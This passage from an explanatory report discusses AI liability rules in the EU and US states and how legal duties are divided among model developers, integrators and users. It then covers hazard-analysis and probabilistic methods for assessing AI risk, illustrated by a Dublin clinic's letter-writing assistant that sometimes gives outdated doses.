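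These rules cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a job rejection caused by a faulty hiring tool. They also exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the result. The clinic isn't a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the assistant, so a claim against it would usually depend on negligence.

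The directive works through national laws, which EU countries have to pass by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, its courts may have to keep using the old rules in disputes between a patient and a company. The old rules also still cover products already on sale before that date, and they left it unclear whether software was a product.

### State laws in the US

American states have also started by regulating the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and will require independent audits from 2028. These laws deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so an old prescription in a letter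 would be far outside their scope.

Other state laws focus on the organisation that uses AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring and similar decisions, and has required them to tell workers when they use it. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that places duties on both developers and deployers of systems that influence important decisions, but lawmakers postponed it before it took effect.

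An Illinois employer and the developer of the model behind its hiring tool can therefore each have duties under an Illinois law. The firm that connected the model to the applicants' files may have none under either law, unless it is also a large developer or makes the hiring decisions itself.

### The case for duties upstream

One argument for putting most duties on developers is that there are few leading ones, and they have the money, the experts and access to the model. A regulator can supervise a few dozen companies far more easily than many thousands, and one correction to a model can reach every product built on it.

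Williams and colleagues accept much of this argument but are concerned about companies that modify a model after its release. They compare three ways to deal with those companies.

| Option | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the companies that modify models | A regulator can act directly against a dangerous change | Many are small, and some can't examine the original model well enough to judge the risk |
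| Make the original developer limit the risk of later changes | The rules cover few companies and build on what many developers already do | It is mostly impractical for open models and may lead developers to forbid useful changes or watch customers too closely |
| Add no new regulation, but issue guidance or clarify negligence law | The law can deal with harms that nobody foresaw | Guidance is optional, and victims may struggle to prove their case |

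They recommend that governments publish voluntary guidance straight away, and that any law on developers require them to consider how others might change their models. For example, a developer could keep a safety margin, monitor fine-tuning done on its own computers and tell customers which changes are safe. Governments would put duties on modifiers only if these measures proved insufficient.

Even then, the duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had added enough protection.

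This caution fits the evidence on actual harm. Williams and colleagues found few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm, although they point out that it is hard to prove the modification was the cause. Waiting is riskier for open models, since nobody can recall them once they are released.

In the Dublin case, upstream duties would help if they led the developer to test how its model handles documents with conflicting dates. That could cut the wrong doses from ten a month to two and reduce similar errors in other products. But the developer cannot know how the clinic files its prescriptions. The proposed rule for modifiers wouldn't apply to the integrator either, since adding a search doesn't remove a safeguard and an old dose isn't the kind of extreme risk the proposal covers.

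Williams and colleagues' comparison with aviation fits the case better. A company that wants to install a new part in a certified aircraft has to show how the part affects the whole aircraft, not just that the part works. For the assistant, this would mean testing the search, the model and real prescriptions together. Requiring official approval for every such change would be excessive for a letter-writing tool, but the test would take a few days at most.

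### The case for duties on users

An alternative puts most duties on the organisations that use AI, overseen by their sector's regulator. A health regulator knows what a safe referral letter looks like, and it can apply the same standard whether a person or a machine wrote the draft. The clinic chose the assistant, benefits from it and has a direct relationship with the patient. If the clinic could blame its supplier, it would have less reason to choose carefully.

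Duties on users can also change what suppliers do. When British financial firms outsource IT, their regulator requires them to make sure the supplier discloses important problems, cooperates with the regulator and allows access for audits. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how these requirements led suppliers to offer special terms to financial customers.

That worked because banks are valuable customers. A small clinic has little power to change a large company's contract. The same paper objects that users may become liable for risks they can neither understand nor control, and that one failure can put a firm in breach of several sets of rules at once. Microsoft funded the research, and it has an interest in who bears the duties because it sells AI services. But the paper argues for extending regulation to suppliers, which does not obviously serve that interest.

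British law already offers a way to do this in finance. Since 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The supplier then has to assess its own resilience every year and take part in crisis simulations. The paper predicts that the few major developers of foundation models will become candidates for designation as banks come to depend on them. However, a regulator would need scarce expertise to use what they report, and a foreign government may object to British rules for its companies.

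If the clinic had all the duties in the Dublin case, it could make doctors check every dose against the current prescription. That would halve the errors but use up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. The clinic couldn't repair the search itself, so it could only complain to the integrator or stop using the product.

### The case for following knowledge and control

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that the user remain primarily responsible but that others share responsibility according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This avoids punishing a firm for something it could not control and puts pressure on whoever can fix the problem most cheaply.

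In the Dublin case, the integrator is responsible. It designed the search, could have tested it with old and new prescriptions, and can remove nearly all the errors. The developer would share responsibility if it knew that its model ignored dates but warned no one. The clinic would share it if its doctors approved letters without reading them, or if staff noticed the old doses and didn't report them.

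The weakness of this approach is that it's much clearer after an accident than before one. A company planning its budget wants to know its duties before a court has worked out who could have prevented what. A rule based only on what a company knew would also reward it for not looking for faults. If the integrator never tested the search with old prescriptions, it could truthfully say it didn't know about the fault. The rule therefore has to cover what a company should have known, and in this case a cheap test would have revealed the fault.

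The party that knows about a problem may also be unable to fix it. The clinic may be the first to notice the old doses, but only the integrator can change the search. The clinic should therefore have a duty to report what it sees, and the integrator should have a duty to investigate and correct the problem within a reasonable time.

The patient should not have to work out which firm is responsible. The product liability rules handle this better by letting the patient claim the full amount from any liable firm and leaving the firms to divide the cost according to their share of the fault. Assigning responsibility by knowledge and control is therefore most useful for deciding who must prevent a fault and who finally pays for it, as long as somebody is clearly answerable to the patient from the start.

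In the hospital with four AI systems, the maker of the risk score knows about the update, and the maker of the ward alarm can adjust the alarm, but neither may know that the hospital has connected the two. The hospital knows about the connection but may not know that the update matters. As the only party that can see both systems, it is the natural choice to keep a list of such connections, pass on notices of updates and arrange a test before an update goes live. It can do that only if its contracts require both makers to warn it of changes and help with the test.

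## How can risk be assessed across the layers?

A hospital that keeps a list of the connections between its AI systems still has to decide which ones to test and what could go wrong with each. Testing each product separately wouldn't have revealed the fault in the ward alarm. An assessor can first list the risks that matter for a product's intended use, then look for ways that parts which work individually could combine badly, and then estimate how often that would harm someone.

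### Starting from the use

Catalogues of AI risks contain dozens or even thousands of entries, most of which won't matter in any one product. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) argues that the intended use should determine which risks to examine.

IBM's framework divides a product into six parts so that assessors can look for the risks each one brings. The table applies it to the clinic's letter-writing assistant.

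| Part | What it means | A question about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | The broad field, as laws often define it | Which medical and privacy rules apply? |
| Use | The specific problem to solve | What could a wrong referral letter lead to? |
| Context | Who uses the product and where its output goes | Does anyone check the letter before a specialist relies on it? |
| Data | The material used for training or fine-tuning | Does it include the names of Irish medicines? |
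| Model | The foundation model itself | How often does it make things up? |
| Prompt | The instructions and other inputs | Could a patient's words change the assistant's instructions? |

No single person can answer all six questions, so Piorkowski and colleagues want the people who know each part best to assess it while they still have the information. The integrator can then reuse some of the answers. If it later builds an appointment reminder on the same model, it already has a list of the model's weaknesses, but it has to examine the new use and context and measure the error rate again.

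The integrator also has to know what its product depends on. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) proposes a classification that helps organisations with little AI expertise list their data sources, models, agents and outside services. For the assistant, the list would include the speech-recognition model, the language model, the cloud host, the search tool and the clinic's record system.

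### Looking for unsafe interactions

Safety engineers, particularly in aviation, often use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to study how the parts of a system might fail together, which a list of parts doesn't show. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

The analysis has four steps. The assessor first identifies the losses to prevent, such as harm to a patient, and the hazards that could cause them, such as a letter that gives an old dose. The assessor then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback they get. In the clinic, the search controls which documents the model reads, and the doctor controls whether the letter goes out. In the third step, the assessor asks how each action in the diagram could be unsafe. The table shows this step for one action, fetching the patient's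 prescriptions.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The search finds nothing, and the model makes up a dose |
| It happens but is wrong | The search puts an old prescription first |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The search runs before the doctor changes the dose at the end of the consultation |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The search reads only the first page of a long list and misses the current prescription |

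In the last step, the assessor works out why each unsafe action might occur. For example, an old prescription could appear first in the search results because of how the search ranks documents and how the clinic files them. Neither the integrator nor the clinic would be likely to find that cause alone, so both need to take part.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to doctors' use of AI to diagnose disease from medical images. It identifies 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. Two of the unsafe actions are failing to properly check the AI's diagnosis and ignoring the AI altogether. The analysis covers only the connection between doctor and product, and deliberately leaves out faults in the data and the algorithm.

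Finding a hazard is easier than fixing it. Hagiwara and colleagues suggest warning doctors when different methods of explaining the AI's diagnosis disagree. They tried this with 40 skin images, scoring agreement from 0 to 1 and treating 0.4 or less as low. One pair of methods averaged only 0.13, so a warning that relied on this pair would appear for most images, and doctors would soon ignore it. The researchers have built a prototype and plan to test its usability.

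STPA can also be useful for everyday products. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried it on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. One was that the chatbot might send people to ecologically sensitive areas. Hong and colleagues said they wouldn't have anticipated many of the hazards without a systematic method. But they worked out new controls for only three of the 50, and the length of the list doesn't show that it includes the most important hazards.

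### Putting ranges on a pathway

STPA shows how harm could happen but not how often. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace estimate this with probabilistic risk assessment, writing out the sequence of events that leads to an accident and estimating the probability of each event. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI is harder to assess this way. Engineers can usually work out how often a power station fails from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates.

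Wisakanto and colleagues' version traces paths in both directions, forwards from what a system can do and backwards from the harms it might cause. For each path, the assessor chooses a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, and records the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. The bands can span orders of magnitude. For example, an assessor might estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 letters gives a wrong dose, instead of giving an exact rate. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question", so they cover many risks roughly instead of a few precisely.

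Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, go further and calculate a probability distribution. They work for SaferAI, a research organisation, and developed their method for large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose a small set of scenarios that represent the danger.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage.
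3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence about AI, usually scores on benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how an AI system with a given score would change each factor.
6. Combine the estimates.

For each factor, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. A computer then picks a value for each factor from its range, multiplies these values, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely different overall values are.

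The same organisation tried the method on nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the AI available in October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of them (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). But a panel of nine human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The estimates for the other eight came from language models simulating experts.

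In the ransomware scenario, the result depended heavily on whether human experts or language models made the estimates. The language models' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 70% too low, multiplying them gives only 2.7% of the correct total (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). In the actual results, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the risk could be more than ten times the language models'. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

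### The clinic's letters from end to end

Suppose the Dublin integrator has repaired its search, but some letters still contain a wrong dose for other reasons. The list of risks by use shows that these errors matter, and STPA shows how a wrong dose could get into a letter. The integrator and the clinic can estimate how often a wrong dose harms someone by using the earlier formula for expected harms, with a range for each factor.

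Barrett and colleagues recommend giving each task to the organisation with substantially better information or ability than others in the value chain. No single organisation here can supply all the factors. The ranges in the table are invented, and each should have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Factor | Who supplies it | How | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters a month | The clinic | Counting them | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
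| Drafts with a wrong dose | The integrator, starting from the developer's results | Checking about 1,000 drafts against recordings and prescriptions | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| Share of these that doctors miss | The clinic | Planting 50 errors | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that a missed error does harm | The clinic, with pharmacists and specialists | Judgement, with few data | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |

If the integrator finds five wrong doses in 1,000 drafts, sampling error alone produces a range about as wide as the one in the table.

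The best guesses match the earlier example, so they again give 0.25 harms a month. The letters do harm about once in 17 years if every factor is at its low end, and 12.5 times a month if every factor is at its high end. The highest result is 2,500 times the lowest, although none of the individual ranges looks absurd.

It's unlikely that all three uncertain factors are at the same end of their ranges. The table's ranges extend from the best guess by a factor of 2.5, 2 and 10 in each direction. If the errors in the estimates are independent, and roughly symmetrical when expressed as multiples, the factors combine like this:

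overall factor = exp(√((ln 2.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 10)²)) ≈ 13

The plausible range is therefore from 0.25/13 to 0.25 × 13, or about 0.02 to 3.3 harms a month (from one every four years to three a month). The average over this range is about 0.75 a month, three times the result from the best guesses, because a few very high values raise it. A clinic that multiplies only its best guesses would underestimate the average harm.

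The same formula shows which measurement is most useful.

| What the clinic and integrator learn | Plausible harms a month |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.02 to 3.3 |
| The exact share of drafts with a wrong dose | 0.02 to 2.8 |
| The exact share of errors that doctors miss | 0.02 to 3.0 |
| The chance of harm to within a factor of 3 instead of 10 | 0.05 to 1.2 |

Even a perfect test of the drafts would hardly narrow the range of the result. The clinic would learn much more by asking pharmacists and specialists to review a sample of wrong doses that doctors missed. They would judge how dangerous each dose was for that patient and whether a pharmacist would have noticed it.

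This conclusion depends on the ranges. If pharmacists had already studied the chance of harm, testing more drafts might be more useful. In the nine cyberattack models, no single factor explained most of the uncertainty, so no single measurement would have removed most of it.

The plausible range also depends on the estimates being independent. A believable wrong dose is both easy to miss and dangerous, so a clinic that underestimates how many such errors there are will also underestimate both the chance that an error is missed and the chance that it causes harm. If the errors in these two estimates are always in the same direction and proportionate in size, the overall factor rises from 13 to 23, and the plausible range becomes 0.01 to 5.7 harms a month. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their models. They treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance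 of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

### How far practice has come

Few organisations appear to do this kind of assessment yet. Davis and colleagues searched for research on auditing how the parts of AI systems work together and found 58 relevant documents among 4,259. In 38 of them, about two thirds, researchers proposed a method instead of applying an existing one.

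The review sorts these audits by the connection they examine. Some examine connections inside one system, such as between the assistant's search and its language model. Others examine how a system fits its surroundings, such as whether doctors read the letters properly. The rest examine two or more AI systems together, such as the hospital's risk score and ward alarm. In this last group, developers and integrators rarely worked together to follow a problem through the whole chain, and most audits tested only one side or the other.

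Davis and colleagues compare AI audits with those in aerospace, where companies have audited the integration of parts since the 1960s. Aerospace audits use independent auditors, follow an established standard, and test at the level where the fault would occur, so a possible fault in the whole aircraft requires a test of the whole aircraft. By contrast, more than half the AI documents don't clearly identify the auditor, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard. About three quarters of the audits were internal, and some reported a model's accuracy as if it were the performance of the whole system.

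The comparison also suggests that audits alone may not solve the problem. The review cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Integration failures were a main cause, even though the industry already had integration audits. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and AI integrators face the same problem whenever a hosted model changes.

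The review's literature search ended in November 2024, so it largely misses the last two years of work, including all the hazard analyses and risk models described above. The search also looked for the word "audit" near terms for AI, so it would have missed similar work under another name. The review therefore can't show how common such assessments are in December 2026.

Some organisations are now testing finished products in the field. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The firms tested the working application rather than the underlying foundation model. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports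 that more than 100 people from over 33 companies took part, across ten industries, and that the organisers published 17 case studies.

One of the main findings was that risks often depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation, which makes it hard to choose the right tests. TechNode Global reported that the organisers therefore recommend involving subject experts throughout a product's life. According to EDB, Singapore's Economic Development Board, experts were essential both for designing the tests and for interpreting the results. The finding is useful but expensive to act on, since a clinic can't leave the whole assessment to software.

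The work has continued in a follow-up programme called the Sandbox, and in 2026 the AI Verify Foundation published case studies from it in healthcare, recruitment, finance and other fields. The number of participants is evidence that companies are willing to test real products, but it doesn't measure whether the tests prevented harm.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed its ARIA programme to evaluate an application at three levels: model testing, red teaming, and field testing with ordinary users. The pilot used low-stakes tasks such as planning meals and discussing television programmes without giving away the plot. Testing the same application at all three levels could show directly which problems appear only when people use it.

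### Too many combinations

Ten connected AI systems have 45 possible pairs and more than 1,000 possible groups of two or more. If their makers also change the models and prompts, nobody can test every combination. This is a particular problem for effects like Neumann and Singh's cascade, which can depend on several parts at once.

Assessors don't have to test every possible combination. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers only the connections that exist, so if a hospital's ten systems have eight connections between them, assessors can start with those eight. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI could have combined their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack in 560 ways, but they modelled nine. They acknowledge that their choice favours familiar attacks, so they could miss a new kind that AI makes possible. Any assessor who shortens a list takes this risk, and should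 record what was left out and why.

### The cost for small firms

A single SaferAI model takes up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the particular danger. A company with five employees couldn't afford that for a letter-writing assistant. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost, rather than the method's value, as the main limit on STPA's use too.

The effort should therefore depend on the stakes, as it does in aviation. US rules allow failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely less than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to reach that total. Nobody needs evidence of that quality for meeting notes. A sensible division for the three products in the earlier example might be:

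| Product | Reasonable assessment |
|---|---|
| Meeting notes | A list of risks by use and a few tests |
| Clinic letters that a doctor reviews | Also STPA, ranges for each factor and planted errors |
| Medical advice that nobody reviews | Also independent testers and a trial with real users |

Small firms can also share the work. If the integrator sells its assistant to 100 clinics, it can do one STPA for all of them and give each a short list of local questions, such as how the clinic files old prescriptions. The clinics can reuse the same set of planted errors. The Singapore pilot has led to a voluntary starter kit for testing, so companies don't have to design every test themselves.

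AI can reduce the cost further. In the hiking example, GPT-4o helped to analyse all 145 losses in a few minutes for less than $2. But an AI tool that looks for hazards can miss them, so *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such tools too. If the same model drafts the clinic's letters and looks for their hazards, it may overlook its own weaknesses. The integrator should at least use a different model and have somebody who knows the clinic check the list of hazards.

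### False precision

A result such as "0.25 harms a month" looks like a measurement, although it may depend largely on one person's guess. Publishing the range helps, but experts often make their ranges too narrow, so the range can also give false confidence. If the result could plausibly be as low as 0.02 or as high as 3.3, a clinic shouldn't approve the assistant just because the best guess is below some limit.

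The estimate is more reliable for comparing repairs. Suppose an automatic check against the current prescription would remove 80% of the wrong doses that doctors now miss. If the remaining errors are about as dangerous as the ones it removes, the check would also prevent about 80% of the harm, whether the harm is one case every four years or three a month. The clinic can choose this repair over one that removes 20% without knowing how often a wrong dose hurts someone.

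A numerical estimate is also easier to prove wrong than a statement that the risk is "low". In the worked example, about five letters a month should leave the clinic with a wrong dose, with a plausible range of two to 16. After launch, the integrator can use software to compare the dose in every approved letter with the current prescription. If it finds 40 wrong doses in the first month, the assessment was wrong or something has changed. The model may be making more errors, or doctors may be catching fewer. The clinic can find out which by planting another 50 errors while the integrator checks a new sample of drafts.
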